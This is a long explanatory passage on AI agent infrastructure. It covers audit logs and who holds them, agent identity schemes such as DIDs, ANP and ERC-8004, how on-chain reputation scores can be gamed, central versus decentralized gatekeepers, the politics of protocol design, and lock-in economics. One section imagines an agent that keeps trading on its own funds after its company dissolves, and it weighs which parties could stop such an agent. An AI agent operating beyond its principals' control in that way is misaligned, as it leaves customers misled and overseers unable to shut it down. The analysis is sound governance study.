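The practices mainly address AI developers. In TechRadar, a security company's co-founder objects that the monitoring they describe covers the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but omits the logins and access tokens a deployed agent uses to act on other people's systems. A company harmed by an agent's mistake would check those logins and tokens first.

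NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and may revise SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs. MeriTalk reports that NIST's road map also includes common concepts for tracing AI systems and sets no deadlines. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), the NCCoE's project on agent identity aims to link an agent's actions to an identity through logging.

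### Three possible holders

Even a complete log is of little use to the traveller if she cannot see it or has no reason to believe it. Who keeps it makes a difference to her, to a regulator and to a competitor of the company that runs her assistant:

| Holder | The traveller | A regulator | A competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's operator | Must ask the company she may be in dispute with | Can demand the log where the law allows, but the company wrote it | Learns nothing |
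| The airline, as relying party | Gets a record the assistant could not edit, without her original instructions | Sees many agents' requests, but only to this airline | If it is the airline's own assistant, may learn what its rival's customers buy |
| An independent party | Can check a copy that neither company can change | Has one place to ask | May learn about business volumes if the holder leaks data |

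The operator has the fullest record, because only it sees the traveller's instructions and what the model read. If the traveller lives in the EU, she can request her personal data from the operator under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though it may withhold trade secrets. A TechRadar article recommends treating an agent's account of its own conduct as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. That is sound advice after a break-in, but in a refund dispute the airline keeps that log and gains if it shows that the assistant requested the $460 seat.

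Comparing the logs is therefore safer than trusting any one of them. Each company's log should show the $400 limit when it arrives and again when the company passes it on. If a company's log shows the limit arriving but not leaving, that company dropped it. If the assistant's log shows that it sent the limit but the agency's log has no limit, a signed receipt from the agency for the exact message would settle which log is right. Shops already return similar signed receipts under AP2.

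Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a way to get part of this benefit with little extra work. Each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the other agent over the connection they already use. The assistant's operator could then no longer secretly rewrite an entry the agency holds. But the two companies could still agree on a false version, and the traveller would have to get the records from them.

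An independent holder removes that dependence. In Emirdag's draft, the agent's operator writes the entries and a separate "Evidence Custodian" receives them. The custodian can prove that an entry existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot tell whether the entry was true when written. A custodian that operators choose and pay also has a reason not to ask them awkward questions. One proposal is to replace the single custodian with public ledgers. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

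### Privacy and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute about a flight also contains the traveller's destination, dates and budget, and perhaps a remark to her assistant about the hospital appointment she is flying to. If the assistant, agency and airline share a job identifier, they can also use it to link her activity across their services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it, or using a different one with each service where nobody needs to link the records.

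Companies have reason to keep the model's instructions, its reasoning and the order in which it checks suppliers secret, since all of these could help a rival. Opaque execution in A2A exists partly to hide such things. Participants in NIST's workshop also noted the tension between keeping prompts and tool-use records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk.

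As a compromise, the operator can keep the conversation and lodge only its hash. If a court later orders the operator to produce the conversation, an expert can check it against the hash. Sharif goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log itself, on the ground that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the content. But predictable content can be recovered by guessing. A flight search has a limited number of routes, dates and prices, so someone who suspects the traveller flew to Boston in May could hash every likely search and look for a match. Mixing a secret random number into each entry before hashing prevents this.

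Deletion is more awkward, because the GDPR gives people a right to have personal data erased and removing an entry breaks the chain. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted entry with a tombstone that keeps its time, its place in the chain and its original hash. An auditor can then verify the entries on either side and see that something is missing. But an operator could use a tombstone to remove the entry in which its assistant accepted $460, and give privacy as the reason. The GDPR allows a company to refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim, so an auditor could fairly ask why an entry disappeared after the traveller complained.

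A lodged hash is equally unhelpful if the operator has deleted the conversation behind it, because the traveller could prove that a record existed but not what it contained. Courts in some countries may presume that evidence a party destroyed would have counted against that party. Without a similar rule for agents' records, an operator that expects to lose a dispute is better off deleting the conversation and keeping the hash.

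## Central and decentralized trust

Every check described so far ends at a party whose signature the airline accepts without further proof, which engineers call a trust anchor. With Visa's protocol the anchor is Visa, and with Web Bot Auth it is whoever controls the operator's domain. Developers disagree about whether agents should depend on a few such parties. Both camps use "decentralized" loosely, so it helps to split the word into three questions:

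- Who runs the servers?
- Who can admit or expel an agent?
- Who can change the rules?

Email, an older system, has no central office that admits members, so anyone can run a server. But Google and Microsoft handle so much mail that a sender their filters reject loses much of its audience. When Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their messages in February 2024, those senders had little choice but to comply.

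Web certificates prove that a website's key belongs to its domain. Dozens of organisations issue them, but the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which issuers to trust. In 2011 intruders used DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, to create a false certificate for Google. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, runs on machines all over the world. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, but all the servers copy one file, which the nonprofit ICANN manages. A single company, Verisign, keeps the register of .com names, and American courts have ordered it to take names away from their holders.

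### Identifiers without a central issuer

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its holder can create without asking a central office. The W3C standardised the format in 2022. In `did:web:agency.example`, `web` is the method, which is the rule for looking up the name. The lookup returns a DID document, which contains the holder's public keys and the addresses of its services. The airline can use these keys to check a signature from the travel agency's agent, much as it uses the key file in Web Bot Auth.

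The method determines how decentralized the result is. Under `did:key` the name is the public key itself, so there is nothing to look up and nobody can revoke it, not even the holder after a thief has copied the secret key. Under `did:web` the document sits on a website, so the holder can replace a stolen key, but the airline again relies on the domain name system and web certificates.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) made the second choice. Its method, `did:wba`, ties each agent to a web address:

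1. The agent sends its DID, the time, a random number and a signature with its first request.
2. The receiving agent fetches the DID document from the matching web address and checks the signature.
3. If it is valid, the receiving agent returns a token for later requests.

ANP needs no central registry because agents describe themselves in files on their own domains, which others can find by following links. Each domain holder admits its own agents and each site can refuse any agent, but nobody can expel an agent from the whole network. Kang and Diponegoro point out that a DID establishes who an agent is but not which community it belongs to, and that an agent cannot be expelled from a community it never joined.

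### Three registries on Ethereum

ERC-8004 records agents on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it as an addition to A2A that would give every agent a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier". It consists of three smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that anyone can run for a small fee.

The Identity Registry gives each new agent a number and a token, which the owner can sell or transfer. The token points to a file that lists the agent's name, its A2A or MCP addresses and the wallet that receives its payments. The Reputation Registry lets anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators post a score. A reviewer can revoke a score, but the contract only marks it as revoked and keeps the record. The Validation Registry lets an agent ask a validator to check its work, for example by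 running the job again with money at stake.

Thousands of computers run Ethereum, and anyone can register an agent there. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the registries, counted 173,473 registrations up to 13 May 2026 and found that 81% were on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Coinbase built and operates Base.

The rules are also less fixed than "censorship-resistant" suggests. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* gives an address for the Identity Registry. On the Mantle blockchain, the contract-inspection site Mantlescan lists an upgradeable proxy at that address. A proxy forwards each request to a second program, and whoever holds the upgrade key can replace that program. The new code could freeze an agent or assign its number to someone else. In the forum thread *ERC-8004 in production*, a developer with a rival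 design objects that one owner therefore controls agent identity for an entire chain.

A developer in the thread *Add ERC 8217* describes a related Ethereum contract as "immutable, ownerless", with no administrator and no way to upgrade it. This prevents abuse but also makes repair impossible. ENS's *Permissioned Registry*, for names on Ethereum, takes a middle course, with separate roles for registering names, removing them and authorising upgrades, so one key need not hold all three powers.

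Many agents have been registered under ERC-8004, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid file and a declared service. On Ethereum, 53% never had a file. An analysis on a research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that ordinary wallets post most of the feedback and that agents rarely rate one another.

The scores are also easy to manipulate. Suppose an agent has *n* = 4 ratings with an average of *m* = 80, and customers want at least *t* = 90. If scores could not exceed 100, the number of perfect ratings it would need is

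```
k = n(t − m) / (100 − t) = 4 × 10 / 10 = 4
```

The contract does not cap ratings, so a single rating of 130 can raise the average of an agent with four ratings of 80 to 90, since (4 × 80 + 130) / 5 = 90. Even with a cap, Xiong and colleagues found that the median rated agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect rating to reach 90. Posting that rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and a quarter of a cent on Base. Owners who are not allowed to rate their own agents can do so from a second wallet.

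The researchers also traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers shared a funder with another reviewer, depending on the blockchain. This method could count honest reviewers as fake if the same platform had opened their wallets, so the true share of fakes may be lower. Regardless of who funded the wallets, at least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no proof of a payment or a task.

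ERC-8004's designers expected separate rating services to filter the reviewers, and did not intend the raw average to be a final judgment. In May, the researchers found that no such services existed yet. Until they do, an agent that bases its spending on the score is at risk. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a global score does not limit how much a buyer can lose.

The problem of cheap pseudonyms also returns, because an owner can abandon a badly rated agent and register a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the registry as providing protocol identity rather than economic identity, which would stay with the party behind the agent.

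### Central gatekeepers

Card networks take the opposite approach. The network runs the directory of recognised agents, decides who is in it and writes the rules.

Platform registries, such as the one in Amazon's AgentCore, are narrower. AgentCore runs agents for companies, and its registry lets customers list and search for agents, control access and keep logs. Kang and Diponegoro note that the registry has no trust scores and does not check that an agent can do what its entry claims. A listing shows that the customer approved the agent, but Amazon can still close the customer's account.

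Infrastructure companies have a less visible form of control. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers, which collect web pages for AI companies, by default on newly added sites. In August it accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, and removed Perplexity from Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that many of the requests came from an assistant fetching pages for people who had just asked a question.

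Site owners can change Cloudflare's settings, but many keep the defaults. If Cloudflare took the traveller's assistant off its list, the airline might never see her request, even though nobody at the airline had decided to refuse it.

| Design | Who runs the servers? | Who can admit or expel? | Who can change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-network certification | The network | The network | The network |
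| Platform registry | The platform | The customer for its own agents; the platform for the customer | The platform |
| Cloudflare's bot lists | Cloudflare | Cloudflare, though a site can override it | Cloudflare |
| ANP | Each agent's operator | Each domain holder admits its own; each site refuses for itself | The project's maintainers, though others can copy and alter it |
| ERC-8004 | The blockchain's operators | Anyone can register; the standard defines no expulsion | Whoever holds the upgrade key |

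### Revocation against exclusion

Central trust allows quick action against a bad agent. If the traveller's assistant is fraudulent, Visa can remove one key and every shop that checks Visa's directory will refuse it. If a thousand shops each kept their own list, they would learn of the fraud one at a time. Central trust also gives victims and regulators an identifiable company with assets that they can sue.

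The same power can be used against people who have done nothing illegal. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents. WikiLeaks' payment company sued Visa's partner in Iceland, and in 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered the partner to reopen the account. Because the payments went through a central party, the court had a company it could order to restore service, but by then donors had been without that route for more than two years. A hobbyist whose agent Visa declined to list would have a weaker case, because she would have no contract to enforce.

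Ethereum's promoters offer a way around this. According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's official account promised that ERC-8004 would let AI services "interoperate without gatekeepers". The hobbyist can register her agent for a small fee, and a card network that disapproves cannot erase the registration. Shops may still ignore it, but she gains a record that others can look up, which matters most where a government or a dominant company wants to exclude her.

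The permanence also protects bad actors from removal. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that hid where money came from and that North Korean hackers had used. Its core contracts had no owner and kept running after the sanctions. In November 2024 an appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction those contracts, because nobody could own or control them. Prosecutors could still charge people, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

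### An agent that outlives its company

Suppose a start-up builds an agent that sells hotel price data to other agents. The agent holds $50,000 in digital currency and pays for its own computing and language model calls. The start-up dissolves and nobody switches the agent off. If the agent spends $20 a day, its funds would last almost seven years even if it earned nothing. After a few months its data becomes inaccurate, but the agent keeps charging for it.

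If the agent trades by card, someone can stop it. The card network certified it under an agreement with the start-up, the money passes through a bank account that a liquidator will close, and customers can dispute the charges. All of this depends on the network learning that the company is gone, so the agent might trade for weeks before it is stopped.

If an agent's identity depends on a domain, as it does under Web Bot Auth or ANP, it lasts only as long as someone pays for the domain. After that, a stranger can buy the lapsed name, publish a new key and take over the agent's identity, along with any trust others had placed in it.

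Under ERC-8004, the registration remains. Quicknode, a blockchain access provider, stresses that the address that owns an agent is separate from the wallet the agent uses. If the owner's key disappeared with the start-up, nobody could correct or transfer the registration, but the agent would keep signing with its own wallet. Customers could post bad scores, and the holder of the upgrade key could rewrite the registry for everyone, but the agent could still sell to any buyer that didn't check the registry.

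The best places to stop this agent are therefore outside the registry. Its hosting company and its model provider can each close its account, and the issuer of USDC, the digital dollar commonly used for x402 payments, can freeze a wallet. Neither the model provider nor the USDC issuer could stop an agent that ran a freely downloadable model and held ether, Ethereum's own currency. Its host could still shut it down if someone noticed the agent and worked out which host it was using.

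A liquidator would face a similar problem, because the $50,000 in ether legally belongs to the start-up's creditors but nobody can move it without the key.

The case favours central trust, though partly because the data became inaccurate. If the data had stayed accurate, customers would have been glad to keep their service through a bankruptcy. If registrations expired unless an identifiable person renewed them, someone could take over a useful agent and an abandoned one would lapse. ENS names already expire, but ERC-8004 registrations do not, and even if they did, expiry would prevent sales only to buyers who check the registration.

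### Shared lists and competing certifiers

Some designs keep the power to admit and expel but divide it among several authorities. The longest established of these is the federated trust list. Under EU law on electronic signatures, each member state lists the companies it has approved to issue the strongest kind of certificate. The European Commission publishes a list of these lists, and a signature that relies on an approved company in Estonia is valid in Spain. All the governments follow the same law, but each can remove only the companies it supervises. Airlines could use a similar system to recognise agent operators, but the European lists cover companies that vouch for signatures, and so far they provide no evidence about agents.

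Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry* would let anyone set up a separate agent registry, instead of having one per blockchain. The developer who objected to a single owner has run something similar since April 2026. Each of three collections of digital tokens has its own agent registry with its own owner, and a directory connects them. The directory's owner can delist a registry for misconduct, but its agents keep their entries there. This arrangement limits the damage from one stolen key. Three collections are too few to show whether buyers would consult such a directory.

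Another possibility is to let several certifiers compete. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* defines how verification providers would check an agent registered under ERC-8004 and assign it a risk score from 0 to 100. The Validation Registry could serve a similar purpose. De Rossi and colleagues allow its validator to be a committee or "a single centralized trusted agent", so the decentralized registry could end up depending on a central validator. This is untested, since Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on the main blockchains by May.

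Web certificates show how competition among certifiers can fail. A website needs approval from only one issuer, so an attacker looks for the weakest, as the intruders at DigiNotar did. Issuers are also paid by the sites they certify. The system recovered because browser makers could drop a bad issuer for all their users. Agents have no equivalent of browser makers yet. Card networks and Cloudflare are the most likely to take that role, which would return the final decision to the gatekeepers.

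A draft described in the forum thread *ERC-8004* puts the check in the asset's own contract. Before an agent could transfer a regulated token, such as a digital share, the contract would look up the verified person or company behind the agent and confirm that a valid mandate existed, whichever key signed the transfer. The dissolved start-up's agent could no longer sell such tokens once its mandate had ended, but it could still spend its ether.

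## Whether protocols carry political choices

Engineers who write agent protocols decide in a specification whether one owner may expel an agent or rewrite a registry, questions that might seem to belong to a legislature. Scholars of the internet have argued for decades over whether such decisions are political. *On the Politics of Standards* (ten Oever, Sullivan and Andersdotter, 2017) outlined the rival views for the people who write internet protocols. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "political", which can mean that a designer wanted to favour somebody, that the design favours somebody whatever the designer wanted, or that the design limits what people can contest later.

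### Intention, effect and room for conflict

Many later writers on the internet built on an argument by the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within them. His best-known example is about two hundred bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, he writes that Moses had the bridges built too low for buses, which made it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, to reach the public park at Jones Beach.

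Winner thought such results could occur without anyone intending them. His other main example is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. He knew of no plot against small farmers, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared.

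He distinguishes the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features, such as adding electronic sorters to the harvester. He argues that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix it in place.

Winner separately considers a stronger claim, that some technologies require a certain kind of authority. An atom bomb needs a strict chain of command under any government. Advocates of solar power say it suits local control but does not require it. Agent protocols do not seem to require either central or local control, since developers have built agent registries both with and without a central gatekeeper.

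Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, applied a similar idea to software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He names four things that constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and architecture, meaning the way a place or system is built. On the internet, the architecture is code. Lessig compares two universities in the 1990s. At Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. At Harvard, the network accepted only registered machines, so the university could trace what each one did. Both networks ran the same basic internet protocols, but Harvard's administrators had added the registration requirement. Global Partners Digital's *Human Rights Internet Framework Brief* (2013) says that human rights campaigners had never cared what type of camera a news crew used, but that Lessig and other thinkers gave them a reason to care about code.

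Lessig also warned that a government can hide its role in a restriction by getting software makers to build it in. Users may then blame the software and never learn that the government was responsible.

Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, studies the people who write standards. Her book *Protocol Politics* (2009) is about IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. One common way of forming an IPv6 address copied in the permanent number of the device's network card, so a website could recognise the same laptop at home, at work and in a hotel. Critics objected on privacy grounds, and in 2001 the IETF published a method that uses temporary random numbers instead. DeNardis sees this as engineers making decisions about civil liberties in a technical forum. According to *Doing internet governance*, her later work with Mark Raymond treats the institutions that set standards as points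 of control over the flow of information.

Her slogan, "Protocols are politics by other means", is better known than her argument. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *A paper* complains that some people take the slogan to mean that the internet is only a political instrument, a claim the contributor does not find in her text.

In *Protocol* (2004), media theorist Alexander Galloway argues that a decentralized network is still a system of control, because a machine can take part only by following the shared rules. The internet's basic protocols let any computer contact any other directly, but the domain name system arranges every name under a single root. Galloway points out that whoever edits the root could make a whole country disappear from the internet within a day. His argument also applies to ERC-8004, which has no gatekeeper for registration but requires an agent that joins to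 accept the registry's definitions of identity and reputation.

In *Tussle in Cyberspace* (2002), David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, and three colleagues use "tussle" to mean the continuing struggle among users, companies and governments with conflicting interests. They accept that no design is neutral, and advise designers to leave the outcome of these struggles open. They argue that if a rigid protocol blocks what a powerful party wants, that party will work around it or break it, while a flexible protocol can survive. They also recommend keeping the things people fight over separate from everything else. Domain names don't do this, because the same name locates a computer and may also be a trademark, so trademark disputes affect how machines are named.

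The traveller's $400 limit shows how these accounts differ. An ordinary OAuth scope has no place for a price, and the engineers who designed OAuth were not thinking of shopping agents. The omission would not be political if politics required intention, but Winner and Lessig could still call it political because it leaves the traveller with less control over her money. DeNardis would ask who could have added a price and in which forum. Clark would ask whether the traveller and the airline can add one without breaking OAuth. They can if both sides support an extension the IETF published in 2023, which lets a request include details such as an amount.

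### What the IETF refused to build

In 1999, the IETF had to decide whether to consider wiretapping requirements when it writes standards. American law required telephone companies to make their networks accessible to police with a court order, and IETF engineers were designing protocols for calls over the internet. After a public debate, the IETF decided not to consider such requirements, and it published its reasons in 2000 as RFC 2804. It considered itself the wrong forum for any one country's demands because laws differ between countries. It also argued that wiretapping features would make protocols more complex and therefore less secure. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is right or wrong, partly because its participants did not agree.

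The Internet Engineering Task Force's refusal in 2000 to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards had less effect than it might have, because police got access through equipment that phone companies added. Cisco, which makes network equipment, published its own interception design in 2004. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, wrote interception standards, and the American regulator extended the legal duty to support wiretaps to many internet calls in 2005. The task force's warning that wiretapping features could weaken security has held up better. In 2024, hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into several phone companies and reportedly reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps.

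In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The following year the IETF declared in RFC 7258 that pervasive monitoring is an attack, whatever its motive. "Attack" here is a technical term for behaviour that subverts what the communicating parties intend without their agreement. IETF protocol writers now have to be able to explain how they considered such monitoring. In an early draft of guidance on human rights, Ten Oever described the IETF community as consistently trying to push back against the standardisation of surveillance.

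TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that encrypts web connections, reflects the same attitude. It dropped a method under which anyone who obtained a server's long-term key could decrypt all the traffic they had recorded from it. Representatives of American banks objected, because banks used the method to inspect traffic inside their own data centres. The IETF did not restore it, and ETSI then published a variant that makes such inspection possible again. A bank can run the variant on its own servers without any change to its customers' browsers.

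In both disputes, those who wanted the function found it in another standard. The IETF's choice still applied to everyone who made no special effort, and for TLS 1.3 that means most websites and nearly all their visitors.

Some participants wanted to make this kind of review routine. Ten Oever and Cath (2017) suggest in *Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280) that human rights could be seen as ingrained in the internet's architecture. They give designers questions to work through about topics such as anonymity and resistance to censorship. The guidance comes from a research group and is not binding. Grover and ten Oever later updated it in *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, which is also for information only.

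Another post in the thread *A paper* doubts that RFC 8280 has had much influence, because Google Scholar showed only two citations. That is weak evidence, since an engineer can use a checklist without citing it. The post makes a better point by citing the IETF's mission statement, which declares that neither the internet nor the IETF is "value-neutral" but disclaims any attempt to mandate or police the use of IETF standards. The writer concludes that human rights are a social problem, not a technical one. Cath and Floridi instead conclude that the work of standards bodies is inherently political and that the IETF has a duty to foster human rights. Cath, who studied the IETF as an anthropologist, describes its participants' reluctance to prescribe how people use technology as a barrier to human rights work.

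### Do Not Track and its successor

Do Not Track is the best-known standard that expressed a value and changed little. A browser adds the line `DNT: 1` to each request to tell the website that the user does not want companies to follow her from site to site. Firefox offered it from 2011, and the W3C started to standardise it the same year. The W3C's working group struggled to agree on what counted as tracking and what a site had to do in response to the signal. The advertising industry's main alliance left the group in 2013.

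Microsoft made the disagreement worse in 2012 by turning the Do Not Track signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers replied that a signal users had not chosen did not express their wishes. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache web server discard the signal from that browser.

Most large sites ignored the Do Not Track signal from any browser, and the W3C group closed in January 2019 without completing a standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards because trackers could use it to help recognise a person's browser.

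Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020 as a successor to Do Not Track, is technically almost the same. The browser adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests, which asks the site not to sell or share the user's personal data. The main difference is that California requires companies covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. From January 2027 California will also require browser makers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

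### The case against politics by design

The two signals are good evidence for the argument in *Requiem for a Dream* (Mueller and Badiei, 2019), which challenges efforts to advance human rights through the internet's architecture. It argues that rights are achieved mainly through politics and institutions, and that talk of governing through architecture can oversimplify how technology and society affect each other. *The Would-Be Technocracy* (Badiei and Fidler, 2021) similarly rejects the idea that design determines social outcomes and calls for studying protocols in context.

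The premises of this argument are hard to dispute. A protocol affects nobody until people use it, and its effects then depend on what they use it for, which laws apply and who profits from it. Its designers control little of this. Writing a value into a standard may therefore only express a hope, and campaigners who spend years in standards meetings could be neglecting the courts and legislatures that might help enforce that value.

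The sociologist Bernard Joerges disputed Winner's bridge story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He pointed out that Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses off his parkways, because rules already barred buses and other commercial vehicles, and that there were other roads to the beach. Joerges concluded that a structure's power comes from the people and institutions that authorise its use, not from its shape. Winner's own account gives him some support, because in it Moses also vetoed a railway extension to Jones Beach, so the bridges were not the only barrier.

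In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella found that the bridges on one of Moses's parkways averaged about nine feet of clearance, compared with a little over ten feet on two parkways north of New York City. This makes it more plausible that Moses kept his bridges low on purpose. But Winner gives the height of a bus as twelve feet, which is too tall for either average, so the difference may have had little effect on who reached the beach.

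Joerges's objection weakens the bridge story more than the general claim, which the tomato harvester can still support. One reply to the objection is that a state can lift a ban on buses in one vote, but two hundred low bridges remain until somebody pays to raise them. Design can therefore keep a decision in effect after the law or motive behind it has gone.

Mueller and Badiei's argument is harder to answer. As they would expect, Global Privacy Control gets its force from law, but the law depended on a signal that browsers could send and sites could read. Without one, Californians would have to object to each company separately, and probably few would. TLS 1.3 shows that a design can have a broad effect without a new law, when browser makers and server software adopt it and users never face a choice. Neither example contradicts their claim that rights are *primarily* a political accomplishment.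 Both sides can accept that design sometimes matters, so it is more useful to ask under what conditions it does.

### A test for political effect

Suppose that a choice in a protocol has political effect if it changes what some people can do to others, whatever its authors wanted. The cases suggest that this happens when three conditions hold:

1. The choice is a default, meaning that it applies unless someone acts to change it.
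2. It is costly to avoid, because the party it constrains has no easy way to get the same result by another route.
3. The relying party enforces it, by refusing a request that does not comply or by treating it differently.

TLS 1.3 and IPv6 addressing show that defaults matter, since most people kept whatever their software did. The IETF's refusal to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards constrained phone companies little, because they had another way to comply with the law. Do Not Track failed because sites could ignore the signal without consequence.

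| Choice | Default? | Costly to avoid? | Enforced by the other side? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wiretapping in IETF protocols | Yes | No, phone companies could add equipment | Nothing to enforce | Small for customers of phone companies |
| Old key method dropped from TLS 1.3 | Yes | Yes for most sites, but a data centre can use ETSI's variant | Yes, a TLS 1.3 connection does not offer the old method | Large for ordinary web traffic |
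| Do Not Track | Only in one major browser, for a few years | No, a site could ignore it for free | Rarely | Small |
| Global Privacy Control in California | In a few browsers | Yes, a site risks a penalty | Yes, because the law requires it | Large for people who send it |

Law or market power can create any of the conditions, so the test does not separate technical causes from social ones. It is also based on the same few cases it explains, and it works poorly for omissions, as the wiretapping row shows.

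Do Not Track relied on the goodwill of websites to enforce a rule against their own interest. Airlines and banks, by contrast, have good reason to check who operates an agent and whether a payment has a valid signature, because those checks protect them. They have much less reason to check whether the traveller had a chance to say no.

AP2 requires every closed payment mandate to state the payee and the exact amount, and the wallet, the card network and the payment processor check both. But the requirement is easy to avoid, because an assistant can instead pay through OpenAI and Stripe's protocol or over x402, or type a card number into a web page. In Europe, rival protocols have to do something similar, mostly because payment law already ties most approvals to a specific amount and payee. AP2's requirement would have more effect of its own if card networks refused to refund agents' purchases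 made without a mandate.

AP2 also allows, but does not require, an open payment mandate to contain a list of permitted shops. If there is a list, the wallet must reject a payment to any other shop. The assistant drafts the list and the traveller approves it, perhaps without much thought. Suppose an assistant with ten million users lists only shops that pay its maker a commission. A small unlisted shop that sells the same shoes for $20 less would lose the sale, although the traveller never decided against it and the wallet followed the mandate she had signed. She could ask for the shop to be added, but she would have to know it existed, and the shop cannot add itself.

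In that situation an optional field meets all three conditions, even though nobody designed it to exclude small shops. This is only a possibility for now, because Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. It would also require an assistant with a large share of shoppers, since a shop can do without the customers of a small one.

Optional fields follow Clark's advice to leave the outcome open, but it matters who chooses. Bucknall and colleagues observe that MCP places responsibility for safety and privacy on downstream developers and end users. In practice the developer chooses first, because the traveller sees only the controls her assistant offers.

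MCP's maintainers could add an optional field for a rule such as "if the fare exceeds $400, ask me". Many developers would leave it empty to keep interruptions rare. An airline would gain little by checking it, since the question might lose it the sale, so airlines would probably ignore the field, as most websites ignored Do Not Track. If a law or a card network made airlines refund every booking that broke the rule, they would start to check it.

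## Why some standards become locked in

MCP's maintainers could add an approval field this year or in 2036. The case for acting early therefore depends on whether the protocol will be harder to change by then. Economists have studied why some standards persist after users have reason to leave them, and their explanations rely on four terms that are easy to confuse:

- A **network effect**, as in MCP's spread, makes a standard more useful as others adopt it. The traveller's assistant gains each time another airline sets up a server.
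- **Switching costs** are what a user pays to leave. An airline that dropped MCP would have to rewrite its server, even if nobody else used the protocol.
- **Path dependence** means that an outcome depends on earlier events and their order, and not only on present conditions.
- **Lock-in** is a state in which users keep a standard because leaving it alone costs more than staying, even if another would serve them better.

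Network effects, switching costs and path dependence can each occur without the others. A messaging app has a strong network effect, but its users could all switch to another app quickly and for free if they agreed on one. A company with an unusual accounting system has high switching costs and no network effect. Path dependence may harm nobody, as when a country's drivers settle on one side of the road.

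Railways show how long path dependence can last. On more than half of the world's routes, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces this width to the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Most engineers have since preferred wider track, but a railway that exchanges wagons with its neighbours has to match theirs. The width has outlasted all of the original equipment because each replacement had to fit the parts that had not yet worn out. A software protocol can likewise outlast every program that first used it.

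### Arthur's model

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how users can become locked in to a technology without anyone planning it. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and the other half prefer B, but each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to later adopters.

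Suppose an adopter's own preference is worth 10, the other technology is worth 6, and each earlier adopter adds 1. If `nA` and `nB` are the numbers who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are:

```
           choose A      choose B
type R     10 + nA        6 + nB
type S      6 + nA       10 + nB
```

An S adopter gives up B when A pays more:

```
6 + nA > 10 + nB
nA − nB > 4
```

A standard becomes locked in when its lead in users exceeds the difference between the two preferences divided by the gain per earlier adopter, which here is (10 − 6) / 1 = 4. If A has 12 users and B has 7, the next S adopter gets 18 from A and 17 from B. This adopter chooses A, the lead grows to 6, and everyone who arrives later chooses A too.

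If adopters who face a tie follow their own preference, a lead of five settles the contest. Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to choose either technology. From an even start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and the contest lasts 25 adopters on average. Once one technology leads by two, its chance is 70%. With a weaker network effect, in which each earlier adopter added only 0.1, a technology would need a lead of 41, and the contest would last about 1,700 adopters on average.

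Intervention also becomes more expensive with time. With 12 users of A and 7 of B, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring S adopters back to B. After another hundred people choose A, the subsidy would have to exceed 101.

In this version neither technology is better for everyone, so lock-in disappoints half of the adopters whichever side wins. Arthur's second example has one type of adopter and a technology that starts badly but improves faster:

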